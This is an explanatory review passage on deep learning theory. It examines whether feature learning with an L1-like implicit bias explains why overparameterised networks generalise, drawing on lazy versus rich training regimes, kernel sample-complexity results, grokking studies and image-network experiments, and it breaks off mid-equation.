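# Does feature learning with an L1-like implicit bias explain why overparameterised neural networks generalise?

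## What does the claim say, and what would it have to explain?

An overparameterised neural network has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Many settings of the parameters therefore fit equally well, and most of them could be useless for prediction. Yet these networks often predict well on new data. One explanation has two parts. First, a network learns features that suit the task as it trains, whereas kernel methods, an older family of techniques, use fixed features. Second, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find solutions that rely on few features, much as if the training included a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Statisticians use this penalty, called an L1 penalty, to find sparse solutions, which have few non-zero entries.

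Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) argue for a version of this view in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. They analyse a small model in which the size of the weights before training determines whether the L1 preference appears. They argue that the regime where such preferences arise is the more relevant one for understanding why deep learning succeeds.

### Networks that can memorise

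A neural network computes its prediction in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Training starts with random weights. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

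Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong, and test error is the share of fresh examples from the same source that it gets wrong. For numerical predictions, both are measured by average squared error instead. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network interpolates the data if it fits every training example exactly, including any noise in the labels. Its training error is then zero, so its generalisation gap equals its test error.

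Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a neural network can interpolate even random labels. They trained a version of Inception, an image network with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels and without the usual safeguards against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one and kept the same settings, training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

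The safeguards helped, but less than one might expect. Weight decay, which penalises large squared weights, and random cropping of the images together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network achieved most of its accuracy without them. Zhang and colleagues write that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

Given these results, the classical theory does not cover such networks, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains. The classical guarantee concerns the whole set of functions that a training procedure might return. If that set has low capacity, which roughly means that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, then training error is probably close to test error for every function in it. Counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches does not rescue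 the guarantee, because Inception fitted random labels, which it could not have done if those functions were a small and simple part of what the network can express. Noisy labels are a further problem. If a fixed fraction of labels is unpredictable, an interpolating network still has zero training error, but no predictor can bring test error below that fraction, so the gap between the two errors stays at least that large however much data there is. None of this contradicts the theory, which gives conditions for success but does not predict failure outside them.

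An explanation therefore has to address which fitting function training selects. It cannot rest on the training procedure alone, because the same procedure produced a useful function from the true labels and a useless one from the random labels. It must also account for the data and the architecture. A plain network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons had slightly more parameters than Inception and also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels without safeguards, but it scored only 52.39% on the test images. A satisfactory explanation would show why two networks that both fit the training data perfectly differ by more than thirty points in test accuracy.

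### Two ways to choose among fitting solutions

A training procedure's implicit bias is its preference for some solutions that fit the training data over others when nobody has added an explicit penalty. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and correct answer 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits this example exactly. The L1 norm of a pair is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

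| Weights (w₁, w₂) | L1 norm | L2 norm | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.4 |

Of all the weight pairs that fit the training example, (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm and puts all the weight on one input. The pair with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), which spreads the weight over both inputs. The two solutions give different predictions for the new input, and the training data can't determine which is right.

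Gradient descent still selects one of the pairs of weights that fit. Starting from (0, 0), each step adds some multiple of the training input (1, 2) to the weights, so they stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The only fitting pair on that line is (0.4, 0.8). An ordinary linear model therefore has an implicit bias towards a small L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues offered this as a hint about deep networks, but noted that it does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

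The bias depends on how the model is parameterised, even when the functions it can express stay the same. Woodworth and colleagues wrote each coefficient of a linear model as a difference of two squared weights. Among the solutions that fit the data, training approaches the one with the smallest L2 norm when the starting weights are large, and the one with the smallest L1 norm as they shrink towards zero. Woodworth and colleagues link these outcomes to two training regimes that exist in neural networks generally.

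### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

Suppose that a network with weights w gives the prediction f(x; w) for input x, and that w₀ stands for the weights before training. For weights close to w₀, calculus supplies a first-order approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) gives how strongly each parameter affects the prediction for x at the start of training. The approximation can be a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights. It is accurate for every smooth model during the first few steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the approximation stays accurate until training ends.

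In that case the network is a kernel method, which predicts for a new input by comparing it with the training examples through a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel. Here the measure is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

When a step of gradient descent corrects an error on training example x′, the prediction for any other input x moves by an amount proportional to that error times the kernel K(x, x′). If the kernel value is zero, the two inputs don't influence each other. In the lazy regime K keeps its starting value, so the architecture and the random initial weights determine which examples affect which predictions throughout training.

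A fixed kernel therefore means fixed features. The entries of ∇f(x; w₀), one for each parameter, serve as the features of x, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. The linear form also gives the lazy regime an L2-type implicit bias. If the initial output is zero, gradient descent in very small steps reaches the solution that fits the training data with the smallest L2 change in the weights, as it did with two weights and one example.

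When the gradients change during training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) changes with them. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) calls training lazy if the NTK stays constant and rich if it does not.

 Feature-learning regime is another name for the rich one.

A network with one neuron and no nonlinearity shows both behaviours. Its prediction is uvx, where u and v are its two weights. The gradient with respect to u is vx and the gradient with respect to v is ux, so the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. Suppose the target is uv = 1 and v starts at 0, so the initial output is zero. If u starts at 10, v only has to rise to about 0.1 for a perfect fit, and the kernel barely changes because u² + v² goes from 100 to 100.02. If u starts at 0.1, both weights have to grow to about 1 for a perfect fit, and the kernel grows 200-fold because u² + v² goes from 0.01 to 2.

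Chizat and colleagues turned this contrast into a general criterion. They compared two relative changes over one small gradient step: the change in the loss, and the change in the model's derivative with respect to its weights. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially while the derivative hardly moves. For squared loss, this is guaranteed when the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

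κ = (distance from initial output to targets) × (size of second derivative) ÷ (size of first derivative)²

In the one-neuron example with x = 1, the distance is 1, the second derivative has size 1 and the squared first derivative is u² + v². That gives κ = 0.01 for the large start and κ = 100 for the small one. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a large κ does not prove that a network learns features.

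### What moves a network between the regimes

Nothing in the criterion is special to neural networks or to large numbers of parameters. What counts is scale, and several settings control it.

One is a constant multiplier s on the output. It shrinks κ in proportion to 1/s, provided that the initial output stays bounded, and pairing neurons so that their outputs cancel at the start ensures this. A large multiplier amplifies the effect of weight changes, so small ones are enough to produce the needed change in the output. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount of order 1/s and the predictions stay within order 1/s of those of the linearised model.

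Increasing the initialisation scale α, the size of the weights before training, has much the same effect as increasing the output multiplier. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, for example, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^q. Increasing α shifts training from feature learning to lazy training.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and gather around the three directions the smaller network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still drops.

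Width, the number of neurons in a layer, matters only through the scaling that goes with it. Consider one hidden layer of n neurons. The NTK scaling gives the output weights a size of about 1/√n, which keeps the initial output at a moderate size. The training signal reaches each hidden neuron through its output weight, so a step changes the neuron's activation by only about 1/√n, or roughly a hundredth with 10,000 neurons. The output still changes by something of order one, because the n small changes, each multiplied by an output weight of size 1/√n, add up in the same direction. As n grows, the activation changes shrink towards zero, so the features stay nearly fixed while the predictions keep improving.

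The mean-field scaling makes the output weights smaller, about 1/n, and raises the learning rate to compensate. The n activation changes, each multiplied by 1/n, add up to order one only if each activation changes by order one, so the features have to change at any width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to deeper networks with their maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. They also showed that the standard scaling, the default in common software, becomes unstable as width grows unless the learning rate shrinks like 1/n, in which case it becomes lazy. Within the family of scalings they studied, every infinitely wide network that trains stably and changes its predictions either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

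At finite width, the change from the lazy (NTK) regime to the rich (maximal-update) regime is gradual. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes it with a single parameter, r, which measures the strength of feature learning. In a network of width n, a training step changes the hidden layer, taken as a whole vector, by an amount of order nʳ, where r runs from 0 at the NTK end to 1/2 at the maximal-update end. The leading error of the linear approximation is of order n²ʳ⁻¹, which vanishes with growing width for every r below 1/2. Networks therefore stay out of the lazy regime in the infinite-width limit only if r = 1/2, which requires small outputs at initialisation.

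Yang and Hu point out that networks of finite width do learn features under the standard scaling, even though it becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit, so the limit doesn't show that ordinary networks are lazy. Karkada found that a standard image network stayed stable at moderate widths and ordinary learning rates, and suggests that such networks may behave much like maximal-update ones. Chizat and colleagues also doubted that laziness explains the success of practical networks, because the image networks they tested became less accurate as training became lazier.

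### Four links in the claim

With the two regimes in place, the explanation breaks up into four statements:

1. Feature learning improves generalisation.
2. Training in the feature-learning regime has an L1-like bias.
3. That bias causes the improvement.
4. All of this holds for practical networks, with their usual architectures, initialisations and training times.

Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true. There is good evidence that feature learning helps on some tasks. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), lazy networks, whose features barely change during training, needed a lot of data to learn to tell whether two inputs were the same, because they could not form the pattern of weights that captures the relation. But in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues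 report that feature learning helps modern image architectures and harms fully connected networks on the same images. If sparse features cause the harm, as the title suggests, an L1-like bias can be present and make predictions worse.

The step from feature learning to an L1 bias also needs justification. The feature-learning regime is characterised by a changing kernel, and a kernel can change in ways unrelated to sparsity. Woodworth and colleagues proved the connection for a model that is linear in its inputs. Networks with nonlinear neurons need a separate argument and a definition of what the L1 norm is taken over, whether individual weights, whole neurons or something else.

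Showing that the bias causes good generalisation is harder still. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that identify a preference for functions with some property, such as a small norm, call that property simplicity, and then treat it as a reason to expect good predictions. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation in the way that classical theory connects the capacity of a class. The two-weight example supports their objection, because the sparse solution (0, 1) is better if the answer depends on the second input alone but worse if the true weights are (0.4, 0.8). Sparsity also depends on the coordinates, since a rule that uses one input can need several after a change of variables. An L1 account therefore needs some reason to think that real tasks are sparse in the coordinates that the network uses. Even then, feature learning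 might improve predictions in some other way, with sparsity as a side effect.

The evidence the claim needs also depends on what "explains" means. If it means that an L1-like bias is sufficient for good generalisation, the claim is false without a condition on the data, because no bias can make a network trained on random labels generalise. If it means that the bias is necessary, one clear case of good generalisation without it is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian kernel methods, whose bias is of the L2 type, generalised well on small data sets with no regularisation. This is a counterexample for overparameterised models in general, but neural networks on harder tasks might still need the L1 kind. A more moderate reading is that the bias is the main cause of practical networks' good performance. Testing that would mean removing the bias while keeping feature learning,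 then measuring how much test error rises. Changing the initialisation scale is not enough on its own, because in the models where the L1 bias is best understood, increasing the scale removes both the bias and feature learning.

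## On which problems do feature-learning networks beat kernel methods?

Feature learning has a proven advantage over kernel methods when the inputs have many dimensions but the correct answer depends on only a few of them. A kernel method's features do not depend on the labels, so they have to cover every direction in which the answer might vary. A network that learns features can use the labels to find the relevant directions, and then needs data only for those. The kernel method can need thousands of times as many examples as the network.

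### Why a fixed kernel needs so much data

Suppose each input x has d entries and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. A kernel is rotation-invariant if its value for two inputs stays the same when both are rotated together. The NTK of a very wide, fully connected network has this property at any depth, as long as the initial weights are independent Gaussians, because such weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

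Given training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a kernel method predicts

f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x)

The labels affect only the coefficients a₁, …, aₙ. The n kernel functions they multiply depend on where the training inputs lie. If the target, the function that produces the correct answers, is a polynomial of degree k, it lies in a space with about dᵏ/k! dimensions, one for each product of k of the d input coordinates. The kernel functions span at most n of these dimensions. Because the training inputs point in random directions, this span is no closer to the target than to any other polynomial of degree k, and it captures only a fraction of roughly n ÷ (dᵏ/k!) of the target.

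Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a precise version. If n is well below d^(ℓ+1), no method with a rotation-invariant kernel can have a lower test error than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. If n is also well above d^ℓ, kernel ridge regression, which fits the coefficients with an L2 penalty, reaches that error. A degree-k target therefore needs about dᵏ examples. With 100 inputs, this means roughly 100 examples for the linear part of a target, 10,000 for the quadratic part and a million for the cubic part. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single input, but a kernel method cannot beat a constant prediction on it until n approaches d³. (The term −3x₁ removes the part that a linear function could predict.)

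Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 and 50 inputs. They fitted linearised networks, whose neurons keep their random initial directions, to a sum of such cubic terms, one for each input. These models did no better than predicting a constant. When they instead pointed each neuron along the axis of one input and fitted only the output weights, the error fell well below that baseline. They chose the axes with knowledge of the target, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn these directions, but it suggests that the random directions limited the linearised networks.

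### A target with four relevant inputs out of 100

A similar count applies to kernels that are not rotation-invariant. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each −1 or +1, and the target is the product of four of them. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four inputs from 100. If the inputs are random, the products for different choices are uncorrelated, so they are like perpendicular axes in a space of 3,921,225 dimensions.

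Once the n training inputs are fixed, every function the kernel method can learn lies in a space of at most n dimensions, whatever the labels are. Averaged over all candidate targets, this space captures at most a fraction n/3,921,225 of the target's variance. For 10,000 examples, that is at most 0.26%. Halving the average error takes at least 1,960,613 examples.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves a general bound of this kind for every method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features with an L2 penalty. The bound concerns the average over candidates, so a kernel designed around inputs 1 to 4 could still learn their product quickly, but it would do badly on almost all the other candidates.

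The data contain enough information to do far better. Twenty-two bits are enough to number all the candidates, and each label supplies up to one bit. A computer that checked all 3,921,225 subsets against 40 noiseless examples would almost certainly find the right one. Whether gradient descent can also find it depends on the form of the target. Theorists mainly study four classes:

| Class | Form of the target | Example |
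|---|---|---|
| Single-index | A function g(u · x) of one direction u | (x₁ + x₂)³ |
| Multi-index | A function g(u₁ · x, …, uᵣ · x) of r directions, with r much smaller than d | (x₁ + x₂)² + x₃x₄ |
| Sparse parity | The product of k of the d inputs, each −1 or +1 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ |
| Merged staircase | A sum of products of −1 or +1 inputs, with an order in which each product adds at most one new input | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |

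The order of the products matters only for the merged staircase. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ belongs to the merged staircase class because the single inputs come first, so the long product adds no new inputs. But x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not belong, because its second product adds two new inputs at once.

### Learning one input at a time

Abbe and colleagues asked which functions of a few binary inputs a network with one hidden layer can learn when the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. They used the mean-field scaling and online training, with a fresh batch of examples for each gradient step. The network can learn almost every target in the merged-staircase class, but any target outside it leaves some error that does not shrink as d grows. For a merged staircase of degree k, the network therefore needs on the order of d examples, while any method with fixed features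 needs on the order of dᵏ.

The reason lies in the first gradient steps. Consider one neuron with weights w, output weight a and a smooth activation function σ, and suppose that the network's output is still close to zero. On average, gradient descent on the squared loss changes the weight on input i at a rate proportional to

a × average of [ target(x) × σ′(w · x) × xᵢ ]

Let the target be x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. When d is large, the initial weight on any single input is tiny. Learning then proceeds as follows:

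1. With all the relevant weights near zero, σ′(w · x) is almost constant. The average of target × x₁ is 1, so w₁ grows. The averages for all the other inputs are 0, so their weights stay put.
2. Once w₁ is no longer tiny, σ′(w · x) contains a term proportional to w₁x₁. The weight w₂ now changes at a rate proportional to w₁ times the average of target × x₁x₂, which is 1, so w₂ grows too.
3. With both weights in place, σ′(w · x) contains a term proportional to w₁w₂x₁x₂. This term correlates with the last product in the target, and w₃ grows.

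Training never pushes the weights on the irrelevant inputs in a consistent direction, because those inputs are independent of the target. The neurons therefore align with the three relevant inputs.

The process stalls for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. The weight w₁ grows, but w₂ and w₃ can each grow only if the other is already non-zero. A pure product of four inputs is worse, since the growth of each weight depends on the other three. With 100 inputs the initial weights are about 0.1, so the gradient for each weight is of order 0.1³, a thousandth of what a single-input term would provide. The network therefore cannot learn the worked example's parity either if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. Adding the shorter products x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ to the target lets the network learn it, but a fixed kernel still has 3,921,225 candidates for the longest product.

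Abbe and colleagues simulated that four-step staircase with 100 inputs and 100 neurons. The network learned the products in order of length, and its error closely followed the theoretical curve until it converged. Their proofs are less informative about problems of this size. To prove that general merged staircases are learnable, they train the hidden weights before the output weights and use a polynomial activation function of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant inputs. With four relevant inputs, that degree exceeds four billion. Plain staircases, such as the simulated one, need much milder assumptions. The theorem also excludes rare symmetric targets, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same when x₁ is swapped with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. The weights on x₁ and x₂ then stay equal, as do those on x₃ and x₄, so the network cannot learn which inputs belong together.

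### One gradient step that finds the relevant directions

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved a similar advantage for multi-index polynomials with d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. For a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions, a network needs on the order of d²r + drᵖ examples, compared with dᵖ for the NTK. With d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, that is about 10,100 examples compared with 100 million, ignoring constants.

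The training uses one fixed set of examples and has four stages. The first subtracts the best constant and linear prediction from the labels. The second takes a single large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay chosen to cancel the initial weights exactly, so that only the gradient remains. The third draws new random biases for the neurons. The fourth trains only the output weights, again with weight decay.

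The gradient step does the feature learning. The neurons start in cancelling pairs, so the initial output is zero and the error equals the target itself. For a ReLU neuron with weights w and output weight a, Damian and colleagues show that the gradient over the whole input distribution is approximately

−2a × Hw ÷ √(2π)

Here H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target does not change along irrelevant directions, so H maps every vector into the span of the relevant ones. For a single-index target g(u · x), Hw equals c(u · w)u, where c is the average second derivative of g. After one step, every neuron points along u or against it, whatever its starting direction. The output weights then only have to fit a function of r variables, which is why the network's sample requirement contains rᵖ where the kernel's contains dᵖ.

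The d² term comes from noise in the gradient. The useful part of the gradient has length about 1/√d. Each example contributes a vector of length about √d, so averaging n of them leaves noise of length about √(d/n). This noise is smaller than the useful part once n exceeds roughly d².

These results require H to be non-zero along every relevant direction. Otherwise, the first step misses some of those directions. Damian and colleagues constructed single-index polynomials of degree p that lack this property and argued, partly heuristically, that gradient methods need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn them. The target must therefore not only have few relevant directions but also depend on them through terms simple enough to detect in early gradients, such as the short products in a merged staircase.

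An experiment tested the theory with ten inputs and a target that depends only on the first, through a quadratic term and a fourth-degree term that each account for half of the target's variance. The quadratic term lets the network find the direction, and the network trained in the four stages reached almost zero excess error with only 100 neurons. The NTK and a random-features model learned only the quadratic term.

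A transfer experiment isolates the contribution of the features more directly. Damian and colleagues trained the hidden weights on one target, then fitted new output weights for a cubic target in the same direction. When the first training set had at least about d² examples, the second stage could make progress with a small number of new examples that did not need to grow with d. When the first set had about d examples or fewer, the second stage needed about d³ examples, as a kernel method with no prior information would.

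### Estimating the sample size for other architectures

Proofs of this kind exist for few architectures. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, offer a rougher method that estimates how the required number of examples grows with the size of the inputs and layers. They study Bayesian neural networks, which describe the distribution of networks that long, noisy training with weight decay would produce. Before the networks are fitted to data, their weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The paper shows that the number of examples must be at least proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that such a random network already resembles the target, so the minimum rises as that probability falls. Rubin and colleagues then compare several ways a random network could resemble the target and choose the most probable.

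For a network with d inputs, two hidden layers and a cubic single-index target, the penalty for fitting the target is d³ if the features stay lazy. The penalty changes if M of the N neurons in the second hidden layer specialise, meaning that they respond to the direction the target depends on. Each specialised neuron adds about d, because a random neuron rarely singles out one given direction among d. Matching the target adds another N/M, since fewer specialised neurons need larger output weights. The total is Md + N/M, which is smallest when M = √(N/d). With 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer, ten neurons specialise and the total is about 2,000, compared with 1,000,000 for lazy features.

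If the first hidden layer is narrower, a different arrangement needs fewer examples. In this arrangement, some first-layer neurons specialise and all the second-layer neurons correlate weakly with the target. When the widths grow in proportion to d, both arrangements need on the order of d examples. In experiments, networks with different input sizes began to learn at about the same ratio of examples to d, consistent with this scaling.

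The method also applies to an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. For a cubic target, a sequence of length L and H attention heads, the estimated number of training examples needed falls from Ld³ with lazy features to √(HLd³) with specialised ones. These figures are heuristic estimates of a lower bound, so they do not guarantee that training succeeds with that many examples. The bound also becomes uninformative when the penalty for misfitting the training data is very strict, which is the interpolating case that makes overparameterised networks puzzling. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that an adjusted penalty would fix this.

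### Few directions without an L1 norm

These results support the idea that feature learning improves generalisation on some targets, but they do not show that an L1-like bias causes the improvement. In their proof, Damian and colleagues use a gradient step to find the relevant directions, then fit the output weights with an L2 penalty. Abbe and colleagues also finish by fitting output weights on fixed features, but without a penalty. In both cases, the second stage is a kernel method that succeeds because the first stage produced a better kernel.

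A target can also depend on few directions without having few non-zero coefficients. For example, a single-index target could depend on the sum of all 100 inputs. The vector describing its one relevant direction has no zero entries, so an L1 penalty on the input coefficients would give no reason to prefer it. The procedure of Damian and colleagues learns this target as easily as one that depends on x₁ alone, because Gaussian inputs and Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution after any rotation. Before training, their network favours no direction, like a rotation-invariant kernel, but unlike the kernel's features, its features can change in response to the labels.

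If an L1 norm explains this advantage, it has to apply to neurons or directions rather than individual inputs. The variation norm, the least total output weight needed to write a function as a sum of normalised neurons, adapts to functions that depend on a few directions, but neither proof shows that training minimises it. The estimates by Rubin and colleagues come closer to an L1 account, since a penalty on squared weights produces a sparse solution in which ten neurons out of 10,000 specialise. But their alternative arrangement involves every neuron in the second layer, so the saving in data does not depend on sparsity.

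The networks' advantage also depends on how the inputs are distributed. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) analyses targets that depend on only a few directions, with inputs that vary much more along those directions than along the rest. The kernel then wastes less data on irrelevant directions, and the gap to the network narrows. In the paper's experiments, adding noise to the inputs quickly reduced the accuracy of kernel methods, while networks lost less. Real data often vary most along the relevant directions, which may explain why kernels sometimes come close to networks on them. On merged-staircase and multi-index targets, however, *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of orders of magnitude.

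### Grokking and the timing of feature learning

If networks generalise because they learn features, their test accuracy should improve when they learn those features. One way to check this is to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but its test accuracy stays poor until much later. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers a and b and has to predict the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed prime p. It trains on some of the pairs and is tested on the others.

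Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delayed generalisation in grokking as a switch from the lazy regime to feature learning. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, as a kernel method would, and learns useful features only after the training loss is low. They expect this under three conditions. The initial NTK must suit the task poorly, or the lazy solution would already generalise. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. The network must also start in the lazy regime.

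The explanation predicts that moving a network out of the lazy regime at the start should remove the delay. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple layered models of training, reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in several settings, for example by shrinking the initial weights or the output multiplier. In *Get rich quick* (2024), Kunin, Raventós and colleagues instead set the initial weights so that earlier layers learned faster. Networks then began to generalise sooner on modular addition and needed fewer examples on a task with hierarchical structure. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalises the two phases, in which training first converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

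*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) complicates this picture with experiments on the output multiplier s, which Kumar and colleagues used to control laziness. With squared loss and plain gradient descent, increasing s makes the gradients grow like s², so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by s² to keep the steps comparable. Transformers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on predicted probabilities, and with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so the step size hardly depends on s early in training. Dividing the learning rate by s² therefore changes the real step size. It also changes the strength of weight decay, because standard software multiplies weight decay by the learning rate.

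Singh and colleagues tested both learning-rate choices on one-layer transformers learning modular addition with p = 113. A larger multiplier delayed generalisation with the adjusted learning rate, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but brought it forward with a constant one. With the constant learning rate, the multiplier acted mainly by making the predicted probabilities sharper or flatter. The spread of the network's final features over different dimensions kept changing throughout training, so the researchers concluded that the network was learning features the whole time.

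The reversal is good evidence that the output multiplier does not cleanly control laziness in these transformers. It is weaker evidence against a slow start to feature learning, because Singh and colleagues tracked the features rather than the NTK, and features can change for a long time before they change usefully.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how useful the features were. At many points in training, they fitted a new linear classifier to the network's hidden features and compared it with the network's own final linear layer. They studied transformers and simpler networks on modular addition, combining permutations and the parity of three inputs out of 40. Before test accuracy rose, the features were already improving slowly and steadily, while the final layer had overfitted the training examples. Chou and colleagues present this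 as a correction to the lazy-to-rich account, since they found no period without feature learning. The result counts against a sudden switch, but it fits a milder version of that account in which the features improve more slowly than the final layer fits the data.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured a similar lag. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on modular addition with p = 31. During a stretch of training that they chose in advance, every network classified all the training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs over 3,000 steps before the network did. In one-block transformers, test accuracy approached 100% even while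 the training loss rose. The researchers used update steps of fixed length, which keep the weights moving when the loss is flat, so the lag may differ under ordinary gradient descent.

In these experiments, useful features emerge before or during the rise in test accuracy, though results differ on whether a truly lazy phase comes first. The experiments are weaker evidence about implicit bias than about timing, because many grokking experiments use weight decay, which is an explicit penalty. Singh and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made generalisation come sooner, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* notes that without weight decay the transition tends to be much later and less sharp. In runs that use weight decay, the preference for a solution that generalises may come as much from the penalty as from gradient descent.

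## Does more feature learning make practical networks more accurate?

For image networks, moving from lazy training to moderate feature learning raises test accuracy considerably. Strengthening feature learning further did little harm in experiments where every training step used fresh images, but lowered accuracy in experiments that repeated a fixed training set. Language models also benefit from smaller initial weights, up to a point. These experiments test whether feature learning helps, but few measured sparsity, so they don't test whether an L1-like bias is the reason.

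Most of the experiments keep the architecture fixed and change a constant multiplier on the network's output. A larger multiplier makes training lazier, so feature-learning strength is the reciprocal of the multiplier.

### From standard to lazy image networks

Chizat and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11. This is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They used multipliers from 1, the standard setting, to 10 million. They subtracted the network's initial output so that every run started from predictions of zero, and trained for 70 passes through the data. As the multiplier grew, test accuracy dropped markedly and then levelled off. To check for laziness, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active for the same inputs before and after training. A share near 100% indicates that the network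 stayed close to its linear approximation.

A second experiment compared standard and lazy training in wider networks, since widening usually improves accuracy. It used VGG-11 with eight times as many channels and ResNet-18 with seven times as many. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. The lazy versions used a multiplier of 10 million.

| Network | Training regime | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
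|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | Standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | Standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | Lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks lost about 30 points of test accuracy, but they also failed to fit the training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that gradient descent progresses far more slowly along some directions of the linearised problem than along others. Most of the gap therefore comes from underfitting rather than poor generalisation. Other methods with fixed features did much better. Two reached 82.3% and 84.2%, and a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4% without altered copies of the training images.

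Chizat and colleagues also compared the standard setting only with lazier ones. They could not test stronger feature learning because multipliers below 1 made training diverge at the learning rate used. They measured how stable the neurons' activity was, but not sparsity or any norm of the weights.

### Fresh images at every step

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning from 0.00001 to 100,000, where 1 is the default under the maximal-update scaling. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

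They trained the networks online, which requires very large data sets, so they used CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with about six million images, and a million generated images of handwritten digits. They tested the networks on the original test sets. For TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they approximated online training by randomly rotating and cropping the images.

A fair comparison needs a different learning rate at each strength. Atanasov and colleagues explain why with a model that has L layers of one neuron each. All the weights start at 1 and stay equal, so a single number w describes them. The model's prediction is

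(w^L − 1) ÷ γ

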